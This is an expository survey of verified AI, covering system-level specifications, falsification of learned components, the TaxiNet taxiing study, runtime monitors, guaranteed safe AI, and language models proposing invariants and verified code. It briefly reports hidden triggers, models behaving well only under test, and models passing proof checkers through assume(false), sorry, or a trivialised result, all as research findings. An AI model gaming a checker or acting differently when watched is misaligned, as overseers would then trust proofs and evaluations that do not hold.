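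When a learned component has no formal specification, *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) suggests specifying the whole system instead. For a car with automatic emergency braking, the specification can be that the car always keeps a minimum distance from other objects. This property doesn't mention images, and it is easy to check in a simulator, where the exact position of every object is known.

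### Five challenges and five principles

The suggestion is part of a research program called Verified AI, which has five challenges and a principle for each. The table shows the principles in the 2017 version of Seshia and colleagues' paper and the main changes in the 2020 version.

| Challenge | Principle in 2017 | Main change in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Modeling the environment | Identify what the system assumes about its environment, and actively gather data | Adds probabilistic models |
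| Writing the specification | Specify the whole system, and use quantitative specifications | Derives constraints on the component from the system's specification |
| Modeling systems that learn | Develop abstractions and explanations of learned components | Adds searches over meaningful features, such as car positions, instead of pixels |
| Fast enough tools for training, testing and verification | Develop randomized and quantitative methods | Adds methods that analyze parts separately and combine the results |
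| Building systems that are correct by construction | Combine formal inductive synthesis with checks at run time | Adds safe learning, previously listed under the fourth challenge |

The first challenge, modeling the environment, is harder for a car than for a device driver. To verify a driver, engineers can usually let the environment do anything that the interface permits. But if every other car may swerve at any moment, an accident is always possible, and the verifier returns useless counterexamples. Probabilities can exclude such behavior, but they have to come from data and are uncertain.

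The view of the component also changed between versions. The 2017 version suggests that a formal specification for it might be unnecessary, and that a "likely specification" inferred from its behavior would be enough for testing. The 2020 version aims to identify which component errors can make the system violate its specification. Its abstract is also more cautious, replacing "provably correct" with "strong, ideally provable, assurances of correctness". A further version, *Toward Verified Artificial Intelligence*, appeared in CACM in July 2022 and divides the program into fifteen principles, three per challenge.

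### Compositional falsification

Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, showed how to find the component errors that matter. In their main example, a car approaches a stationary vehicle. Radar measures the distance up to 30 meters, and beyond that the braking system relies on a camera and an image classifier. The car starts at up to 40 mph and up to 60 meters away, and it must not hit the vehicle. The search uses two imaginary classifiers, one that is always right and one that is always wrong:

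1. Simulate the car with the perfect classifier from many starting speeds and distances. If it crashes, better image recognition would not have helped.
2. Repeat this with the always-wrong classifier. If the car still avoids a crash, the classifier's answer doesn't matter.
3. Keep the starting conditions that are safe with the perfect classifier and unsafe with the always-wrong one. These form the *region of uncertainty*.
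4. Look for images that the real classifier gets wrong, but only at distances in this region.
5. Simulate the car with the real classifier and these images to see whether the errors cause a crash.

As a simplified example, suppose the car starts 50 meters away and brakes as soon as it detects the obstacle. If it can stop within 25 meters, radar alone prevents a crash. If it needs 60 meters, it will crash whichever sensor detects the obstacle. The outcome depends on the camera only if the car needs between 30 and 50 meters to stop.

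The fourth step would still be infeasible if it searched over pixels, so Dreossi and colleagues describe each picture by three numbers: the other vehicle's sideways position, its distance and the brightness. A program turns these numbers into an image. They tested AlexNet, a well-known image classifier, on 1,000 such images and interpolated between the results to map its errors. AlexNet recognized cars in either lane better than cars in the middle of the road.

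The table shows the results of running the full simulation with some of these images. The margin is the smallest distance during the run, and a negative value means a crash.

| Starting speed and distance | Position of the other vehicle | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph, 40 m | middle | −24.60 |
| 27 mph, 45 m | middle | −23.86 |
| 27 mph, 45 m | far right | 9.09 |
| 31 mph, 56 m | middle | −24.38 |
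| 31 mph, 56 m | far left | 12.41 |

Other errors were harmless. A second classifier, Inception-v3, missed a vehicle 4.88 meters away, but the braking system uses radar at that distance. A test of the classifier alone would have counted this miss as a failure like any other.

The third step can discard too much. A classifier that is right in one frame and wrong in the next might make a car alternately brake and accelerate, which could be worse than either extreme. The fourth step only takes samples, so it can also miss errors. Dreossi and colleagues say that the same scheme could produce a proof if a verifier handled both idealized systems and the search covered the whole region of uncertainty. They don't expect such a proof for realistic systems, which have complicated motion and parts that nobody can inspect.

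### Scenic and VerifAI

Three numbers are enough to describe one vehicle on an empty road, but most traffic scenes need a richer description. *Scenic* (2020) presents a programming language for describing them. A Scenic program defines a probability distribution over scenes and over how the people and vehicles in them behave. About 20 lines can describe bumper-to-bumper traffic, and every run produces a different traffic jam. The programmer can make some conditions strict, such as where cars may stand, and others only likely. As *David vs. Goliath* (2025) explains, Scenic can randomly choose details the programmer leaves open, such as a car's model and color.

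*VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019) introduced a toolkit that uses such descriptions for testing. VerifAI picks a scene, runs the simulation and computes the margin by which the system meets or violates its specification. Like the falsifier used for mining requirements, it can steer the search toward violations. It also records every violation in a table so engineers can look for what the failures have in common.

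### The aircraft-taxiing study

*Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) applied both tools to TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a runway. A neural network uses images from a camera on the right wing to estimate the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centerline. A conventional controller then uses these estimates to steer.

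Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 meters of the centerline. Many tests started up to 8 meters away from it, so the team used a weaker requirement for them, here in the notation of signal temporal logic:

eventually[0, 10] always (distance from centerline ≤ 1.5).

The aircraft has ten seconds to reach the centerline and must then stay near it until the 30-second simulation ends.

The Scenic program varied the aircraft's position across and along the runway, its heading, clouds, rain and the time of day. The Berkeley researchers didn't know which images Boeing had used for training, so they could not aim their tests at gaps in the data. In more than 4,000 random runs, TaxiNet met the requirement in 55.2% and the aircraft left the runway in 9.1%.

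The results pointed to three causes:

- **Dim light:** TaxiNet consistently failed in the early morning.
- **A runway crossing:** The aircraft veered off the runway if it started near the 1,450-meter point, where another runway crosses and interrupts the markings.
- **Shadows:** On clear afternoons the results fluctuated, even though the runway was bright and easy to see. The researchers noticed that the aircraft's own shadow moved across the image during those hours. When they switched off shadows in the simulator, the fluctuations disappeared.

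They also repeated the failed runs with exact positions in place of the network's estimates. Every run then met the requirement, so the failures came from the network, not the controller.

### Retraining on counterexamples

Developers can add such failures to the training data. *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation* (Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) describes this as a form of CEGIS in which the network is the program to be synthesized. The paper tests it on squeezeDet, a network that draws boxes around cars, using synthetic road images. The network's boxes were correct 98% of the time on ordinary test images, but only 62% of the time on counterexamples found by random sampling. Adding 750 counterexamples to the 1,500 training images raised the share of correct boxes by an average of 14 to 16 percentage points across several sets of difficult images. Cropping, flipping and blurring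 existing images, the usual way to extend a training set, raised it by 5 points.

The researchers then repeated the process. Finding enough counterexamples took about 6 hours in the first round, 14 in the second and 26 in the third, and they stopped the fourth search after more than 50. Dreossi and colleagues treat the growing search time as an informal measure of increasing assurance. But the search was random, so a long search is only weak evidence against failures that are rare in the scenes it samples. After three rounds, the network that was most precise on the ordinary test images still got 16% of its boxes wrong on first-round counterexamples held back for testing.

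Fremont and colleagues retrained TaxiNet in several ways, always with as many images as Boeing had used:

| Training images | Met the requirement | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing's original selection | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Random scenes from the Scenic program | 82% | 3.9% |
| The same range of scenes, sampled more evenly | 83% | 0.6% |
| More scenes near the crossing and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

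More varied images accounted for most of the improvement and removed the dependence on time of day and clouds. The extra images of the crossing helped there, but the aircraft still strayed several meters from the centerline and performed worse on the rest of the runway.

Adding failures to an existing training set was less successful. The researchers took the network in the second row, added 20% more images to its training set and continued training. The share of successful runs rose from 82% to 85% with ordinary random scenes, stayed at 82% with scenes chosen because the network tended to fail on them, and fell to 73% with images of the crossing alone. Counterexamples help find what is wrong, but training on too many of them can make the network worse elsewhere.

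A system that fails in 14% of runs is not safe enough, as Fremont and colleagues say, though TaxiNet was a prototype that Boeing never intended to deploy. The percentages depend on the Scenic program, which made early mornings and large initial deviations as likely as easier conditions, so they don't predict how often a real aircraft would fail. They are still useful for comparing networks.

### From the simulator to the road

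Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, tested whether failures found in simulation also occur with a real car. In their scenario, the car turns right while a pedestrian crosses the road, hesitates and walks on. To be safe, the center of the car must stay more than 2.5 meters from the pedestrian. They built a detailed digital copy of a test track in California and simulated 1,294 variations of the scenario, of which 2% were unsafe. They selected seven variations and ran them on the track with a pedestrian dummy and a car controlled by the open-source software Apollo.

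| Result in simulation | Variations | Runs on the track | Unsafe runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but similar to unsafe cases | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Clearly safe | 2 | 5 | 0 |

One of the unsafe runs ended in a collision. The results suggest that simulation is a good way to choose track tests, though the numbers are small. This is useful because about 25 track runs took about eight people a full day.

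Simulation was much less reliable at predicting a particular run. One variation had a smallest distance of 5.85 meters in simulation and 1.94 meters on the track. Fremont and colleagues compared whole trajectories by their largest deviation in position or timing. If engineers could prove a small enough limit on this deviation, a guarantee from the simulator would carry over to the real car. In the four runs with usable data, the average deviation between the track and the simulator was about 5 to 11 meters or seconds, far too large for a 2.5-meter limit. The researchers conclude that their simulator was too inaccurate to derive guarantees for the real system.

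The causes of the six unsafe runs support specifying the whole system. In the collision, Apollo failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. In another run, it wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. In the other four, it kept switching between yielding and overtaking, which a perfect image classifier would not have prevented.

A test can also miss a danger because the environment model leaves it out. The TaxiNet team could find the shadow problem because the flight simulator draws shadows and the Scenic program varied the time of day. The same network would have performed better in a simulator without shadows. The program did not vary snow or other aircraft, so the study did not test their effects.

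### Monitors, backups and probabilities

Seshia and colleagues accept that some situations will always lack a guarantee. One of their answers is to find assumptions about the environment under which the system meets its specification, then check them while the system runs. For TaxiNet, these might be that there is enough daylight, that no shadow is in view and that no crossing is near. If one fails, a pilot takes over. The system can check some of these assumptions with just a clock and a map, but detecting a shadow may require another image classifier, which has no formal specification either. In 2020, Seshia and colleagues reported that algorithms could find suitable assumptions only in very simple cases.

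Another answer is to pair the learned component with a simple backup that engineers can verify. In this design, called Simplex, a monitor switches to the backup while the backup can still keep the system safe. For example, a car that travels at 20 meters per second and can brake at 8 meters per second squared needs 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 meters to stop. If the monitor checks the distance to an obstacle every tenth of a second, the car can travel another 2 meters between checks. The monitor must therefore start braking at 27 meters to ensure that the car stops in time whatever the neural network does.

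This guarantee depends on the distance sensor, the brakes and the road. On ice, where the car might brake at only 2 meters per second squared, it would need 100 meters to stop. The design also requires a safe action that is always available, and stopping isn't an option for an aircraft in flight.

A third possibility is to prove that failures are rare. If a system passes 4,000 independent random tests without a failure, one can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate under the same conditions is below about 3 in 4,000. But those conditions can change. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that completes a million miles safely. If people later drive more aggressively around such cars, the result may no longer apply. Combining two detectors can greatly reduce the failure rate. If each misses one object in a thousand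 and their errors are independent, both miss the same object only once in a million cases. Their errors would not be independent in fog that affects both.

Aviation shows why testing alone is rarely enough. Regulators expect a catastrophic failure of a large airliner's systems to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. By the calculation above, showing this through testing would take about three billion hours without a failure. For software, US and European regulators therefore accept evidence about how developers built and checked it. Under the standard DO-178C, developers trace the code to written requirements and test it against them, and a supplement, DO-333, allows formal proofs to replace some of the tests. A neural network fits this scheme badly because its weights come from data, not written requirements. In 2024, the European regulator EASA proposed additional evidence,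 including that the training data cover the intended operating conditions and that the network performs well on new data.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend such guarantees to AI systems in general, including systems more capable than people. Their 17-member group includes Seshia and Barrett, as well as the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. A *guaranteed safe* system, in their definition, requires three components:

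- **A world model** describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world.
- **A safety specification** states which effects are acceptable.
- **A verifier** provides a guarantee that the system meets the specification, according to the world model.

These correspond to the environment model E, the property Φ and the verifier from the first section, but E now has to cover everything the AI system might affect. The guarantee can be a proof for all inputs, a proven upper bound on the probability of harm, or an estimate that converges to that bound as computing time increases. It applies to the AI together with the surrounding hardware and software, so it might rest on a verified backup rather than on a proof about the network. This option matters because current verifiers can handle only small parts of language models.

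Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests can't provide enough assurance for dangerous systems. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of release. Someone could give a model a hidden trigger that testers have almost no chance of finding, and a model that recognizes when it is being tested could behave well only then. The group also notes that about a quarter of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and that a better theory of engineering later reduced the rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

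The bridge comparison also shows where the proposal is open to objection. Engineers can calculate the load on a beam accurately, but nobody has comparable equations for how people will react to an AI system. Under the definition, the world model should include every future effect that matters for safety and, where possible, err on the side of including too much. For city traffic, Seshia and colleagues had warned that models this broad produce so many false alarms that verification becomes useless. A narrower model could leave out something that affects safety, such as the shadow in the TaxiNet case.

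The whole system can also be hard to specify. Seshia and colleagues could specify the braking system without defining a pedestrian because the distance between two objects is easy to define. A general-purpose assistant might be required to cause no harm, and harm is at least as hard to define as a pedestrian. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and suggest using definitions suited to one context, or several specifications at once.

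Their strongest reply is that testing also depends on a model of the world, because it assumes that conditions in use will resemble those in the tests. A written world model at least makes these assumptions explicit, so others can examine them. That is a good reason to state the assumptions, but stated assumptions can still be wrong. In the pedestrian study, a detailed model of a few streets and only one pedestrian still overestimated the smallest distance in one run by almost 4 meters.

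## What changes when a language model proposes the candidates?

The learners described so far found candidates by solving constraints, enumerating expressions or following gradients. A language model can instead read a program or specification and write a likely invariant, function or proof. A solver or proof checker then determines whether the candidate is correct.

Soundness survives because the checker doesn't rely on where a candidate came from. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Quokka*, prove this for loop invariants. Suppose a language model proposes the invariant q to help prove a property p. Their tool sends a verifier two queries:

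1. Is q true every time the program reaches the loop?
2. Does p hold in every run that satisfies q?

If both queries return yes, p is proved. If the second query finds a run that violates p, p is false even if q is not an invariant, because that run is also a run of the original program. In every other case, the tool returns "unknown". A bad guess can therefore waste time, but it can't cause a wrong answer as long as the verifier is sound.

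Like gradient descent, a language model can't prove that no candidate of the assumed form exists, so if the task is impossible, it can only keep proposing candidates.

### A proposed invariant and its repair

Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors*, work through this program, in which m is positive:

```
a = 0;
for (j = 1; j <= m; j++) {
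  if (unknown()) a++; else a--;
}
assert(-m <= a && a <= m);
```

GPT-4o proposed three conditions: −(j − 1) ≤ a ≤ j − 1, j ≥ 1 and m > 0. All three hold at the start and every step preserves them, but they don't imply the assertion. Even combined with the exit condition j > m, they allow the state m = 1, j = 5, a = 3, which violates a ≤ m. The real program never reaches this state, because with m = 1 it leaves the loop at j = 2. Like x = −5 in the first section, this state is a counterexample to the proof.

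When Li and colleagues told the model only that its conditions were too weak, it replaced the first one with −m ≤ a ≤ m. This is the assertion itself, and a loop iteration can break it. For example, from m = 1, j = 1 and a = 1, the next a can be 2. Their tool, Loris, therefore asks the model to explain why the assertion should follow. A language model translates each step of the explanation into a formula, and Z3 checks the formulas. In this case, Z3 rejected the step "j > m, so j = m + 1", and the model then added the condition j ≤ m + 1. With this condition, the loop can end only at j = m + 1, which gives −m ≤ a ≤ m, and the proof succeeds.

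The translation into formulas is unreliable. Li and colleagues inspected 108 translated steps by hand and found 90 correct. A mistranslation produces a misleading hint but not a false proof, because a separate tool, Frama-C, checks the invariant.

### Loop invariants

*Neuro-Symbolic Software Verification* (Pirzada, Parsert and colleagues, 2026) compares a language model with purely symbolic verifiers on 499 problems, allowing ten minutes per problem. The paper's tool, VerIbMC, first runs the verifier ESBMC by itself, then tries simple comparisons between variables and constants, and asks a language model last. If the model's proposal fails, VerIbMC splits it into parts and keeps those that ESBMC can prove.

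In one of their examples, x starts at 1 and y at an unknown value. While x ≤ 10, the loop sets y to 10 − x and then raises x by 1. The task is to prove that y < 10 at the end. A model might propose

y = 0 and (x = 1 or x + y = 11).

The first part of the guess is false, but the second is an invariant and is enough for the proof. At the end x is at least 11, so y = 11 − x ≤ 0.

The table shows the number of problems solved. SV-COMP is a yearly competition for software verifiers.

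| Tool | Four collections made for invariant-finding tools | SV-COMP programs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerIbMC with GPT-OSS-120B | 346 | 85 | 431 |
| CPAchecker | 206 | 76 | 282 |
| 2ls | 137 | 57 | 194 |
| ESBMC with k-induction | 102 | 43 | 145 |

The lead is large on the first four collections, which are mostly short programs with one loop. It is much smaller on the SV-COMP programs, some of which contain arrays, pointers and nested loops. Fourteen of the 431 proofs hold only if integers can grow without limit. All the problems are public, so the model may have seen some in training.

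Wei and colleagues used a stronger symbolic baseline, the verifier UAutomizer, on 866 SV-COMP programs averaging 52 lines. With a 60-second limit, GPT-5.2's invariants helped solve 21 programs that UAutomizer could not solve alone. With a 500-second limit, they helped solve only one such program, so the model mostly saved time on this set. It helped more on a separate set chosen for difficulty, where their tool Quokka solved 24 programs in about four minutes and UAutomizer solved none in ten.

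False invariants were a minor cause of failure. Wei and colleagues examined 50 runs that had timed out and found a false invariant in only seven. In 19, the model had just repeated the assertion to be proved, and in nine it had proposed something trivial, such as a simple bound.

Researchers disagree about what to tell the model when a proposal fails. Bharti and Jalote (2025), in *Loop Invariant Generation*, gave Z3's counterexamples to OpenAI's reasoning models and solved all 133 problems in one collection, with one or two proposals per problem. Pirzada and colleagues found that counterexamples often made results worse, particularly with small models, so they return only lists of proved, refuted and undecided conditions. Li and colleagues solved 445 of 460 programs in at least one of five runs with GPT-4.1, while two tools that use counterexamples solved 414 and 409 with the same model.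 The best form of feedback probably depends on the model. The 133-problem collection can't show which form is best, since several tools now solve all or nearly all of it.

Many problems need little feedback. In tests by Pirzada and colleagues, 65% of the problems that a language model helped solve took one round, though the slowest took 171. However, *LLM For Loop Invariant Generation and Fixing* (2025) reported that models often need many samples to produce a correct invariant.

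### Program synthesis

*Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?* (Egolf, Zhou and Tripakis, 2026) compares language models with the best symbolic tool for each of four tasks. GPT-5 got one attempt per problem. Qwen, an open model with 32 billion parameters, could retry without feedback until time ran out. The time limit was 10 minutes for the first three tasks and 15 for the fourth.

| Task | Problems | Symbolic tool | GPT-5 | Qwen |
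|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax-guided synthesis | 148 | 137 (cvc5) | 143 | 96 |
| State machines from temporal logic | 433 | 396 (ltlsynt) | 229 | 50 |
| Missing parts of distributed protocols | 171 | 140 (PolySemist) | 136 | 102 |
| Recursive functions | 42 | 41 (Cataclyst) | 41 | 39 |

GPT-5 narrowly beat cvc5 at syntax-guided synthesis, but its successful runs averaged 29 seconds, compared with 1.8 for cvc5. The tools failed on different problems, and between them they solved 147 of the 148. In the first two tasks, Egolf and colleagues chose only problems that have solutions, so the comparison leaves out symbolic tools' ability to prove that a problem has none. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and newer models would probably do better.

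The second task resembles hardware design because the answer is a controller that must react correctly to every sequence of inputs. GPT-5 solved 229 problems when it wrote in SMV, the input language of a model checker, but only 150 when it wrote in AIGER, a low-level circuit format. In AIGER, 145 of its answers had syntax errors.

A weakness of repeated sampling is that a language model can propose the same candidate more than once, which an enumerative solver doesn't do. On the protocol task, only 7,326 of Qwen's 16,824 answers were distinct.

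One can combine the two by letting a language model guide an enumerative search. Hinnerichs, Dumančić and Yorke-Smith (2026), in *Narcissus*, ask the model for a handful of programs before the search starts and never call it again. Suppose five of ten proposals have OR as their outermost operation, and four of those five have AND as its first input. When the search has built an OR with an empty first input, AND gets a score of 4/5 for that position. Earlier methods counted how often AND occurs anywhere. Narcissus also favors fragments that recur in the proposals and programs of about the same size. Every other choice the grammar allows keeps a positive score, so wrong proposals normally only delay the search. (One version keeps just the 1,000 best partial programs, and it can still discard the right one.)

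This matters most when the proposals are poor. On 587 bit-vector tasks, the model's own programs solved about 1%. Narcissus solved 350, and a search without guidance solved 302. The older kind of guidance solved at most 102, because it ranked any operation missing from the proposals too low to be tried. The specifications are input-output examples, so a solution fits those examples but isn't proved correct for other inputs.

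Language models can also help inside an SMT solver. A solver often can't answer "satisfiable" when a formula contains a quantifier, as in "for all z, f(z) ≥ z". If a language model suggests f(z) = z, the solver only has to check that z ≥ z. In *LLM-Guided Quantified SMT Solving over Uninterpreted Functions* (2026), cvc5 solved 226 problems alone and 641 with proposals from GPT-4.1. Raising the time limit from 24 seconds to 20 minutes didn't help cvc5 solve any more problems. *Verifiable LLM-Guided Focal SMT Solving for Quantified Arrays* (2026) reports that Z3 with a language model solved 701 problems containing quantified arrays, while Z3 and 21 configurations of cvc5 together solved 623.

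### Code with machine-checked proofs

A language model can also write a whole program together with the proof that it meets a specification. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, tested nine models on this in Dafny, Verus (for Rust) and the proof assistant Lean. Each model usually got five attempts per task and received the checker's error messages after each failure.

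| Language | Tasks | Best single model | At least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 2,334 | 68% | 82% |
| Verus | 2,166 | 31% | 44% |
| Lean | 2,361 | 18% | 27% |

Dafny and Verus pass most of the proof work to an SMT solver, while in Lean a language model has to write more of the proof itself. Verus programs use machine integers, so their proofs must also rule out overflow. Bursuc and colleagues add that models were trained on less Verus code, and that the Lean code in their training data was mainly mathematics.

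On DafnyBench, which provides the programs and leaves out only hints such as invariants, the best result rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89% for a single model in 2025. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) cautions that DafnyBench doesn't fully test whether a model can repair a specification or work within a large code base.

The benchmark results come from off-the-shelf models on tasks that typically need fewer than 100 lines of code. Systems built to prove theorems had higher success rates in mathematics. Bursuc and colleagues cite Seed-Prover, which in August 2025 proved 78.1% of a set of formalized past olympiad problems. It also solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad when combined with a geometry engine.

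That success carries over only partly to software. An olympiad problem comes with an agreed statement, so a reader who trusts the checker needs to confirm only that the formal version matches it. For most software, somebody has to write the specification first.

The checking process must also be hard to bypass. In Verus, a model can write `assume(false)`, and the verifier then accepts the code because anything follows from a false assumption. In Lean, it can write `sorry` in place of a missing part of a proof. A model may also replace the required result with `true`. Bursuc and colleagues reject answers that contain such tricks and don't let the model edit the specification.

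Coding agents now also write verifiers, such as Vibecheck, and a solver can check parts of that code. *From Vibe Coding to Vibe Proving* (Vojdani, 2026) describes SAIL, in which a language model writes rules for computing bounds, such as "if 1 ≤ x ≤ 3, then 1 ≤ x² ≤ 9". An SMT solver must prove that each rule never excludes a possible value. If a rule does, the solver returns a counterexample and the model revises the rule.

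### What the checker cannot catch

The checker compares a program with its specification, so it can't detect a mistake in the specification. In Vojdani's example, the function Abs should return the absolute value of i, but the specification requires only that the result r satisfy r ≥ 0, so Dafny verifies a program that always returns 0. If the specification of a sorting function requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list passes.

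A solver can expose some of these gaps. One asks it for two different results that the specification allows for the same input:

r₁ ≥ 0 and r₂ ≥ 0 and r₁ ≠ r₂.

For i = 5, it might return 0 and 5, which shows the user that the specification is incomplete. With the extra requirement that r is i or −i, the query becomes unsatisfiable, so the specification determines the result. Distinguishing inputs rely on the same idea. The test is less useful when several results are acceptable, as with a program that may return any short route.

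Hardware properties can also be *vacuous*, or true for an irrelevant reason. Suppose an engineer wants every request to a circuit to receive a grant within three cycles, and a language model writes "if request and ready are both 1, a grant follows within three cycles". If a design fault keeps the two signals from ever being 1 together, the property holds even though the circuit never grants anything. To detect this, the engineer can have the model checker search for a run in which both signals are 1. A related problem is that a state machine that gets stuck has no infinite runs, so it trivially satisfies any statement about all its infinite runs. Egolf and colleagues therefore had the model checker reject machines that can get stuck.

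A specification can also be precise and still differ from what the user meant. Vojdani describes a user who wanted a sequence that starts 0, 0, 1 and in which every later term is the sum of the previous three. The user mistyped n − 3 as n − 4, so the definition referred to position −1 when n = 3 and didn't verify. The language model added a special case for n = 3 and left the typo in. Everything then verified, but the sequence is wrong starting at n = 5, where the term is 3 instead of 4.

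Bursuc and colleagues inspected five successful answers for each combination of language and data source to measure how common such errors are. About 9% of the specifications were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations of the original task. So in nearly a quarter of the inspected successes, the model had proved something other than what the benchmark's creators intended. The sample is small, and the rate may differ for specifications that people write, because language models had translated many of these from one language to another.

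One remedy is to translate the formal specification back into plain language. The developers caught the error in the sequence this way, because the description mentioned the added special case. In claimcheck, which fernanda announced in *New open tool*, a language model translates each formal statement into English without seeing the original requirement. The tool then compares the translation with the requirement and flags differences. Hiding the requirement should keep the model from repeating it, but the announcement gives no figures for how many errors the tool finds. Mitchell and Shaaban (2025) propose in *Position* to show users each specification in plain language, with its likely effect on the code, and let them approve or reject it. This still depends on users reading carefully, and the translation can be wrong too.

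Testing can reveal where a proof's assumptions fail. Amazon's developers proved properties of a simplified version of Cedar, its language for access rules, and then compared that version with the production code on millions of generated inputs. According to Vojdani, the developers found four bugs through the proofs and another 21 through testing. Vojdani also tested a proved version of Abs against Java's on 1,000 inputs. The results differed for one input, −2,147,483,648, whose absolute value is too large for a 32-bit integer. Java returned the negative number unchanged, while the proof assumed integers of unlimited size.
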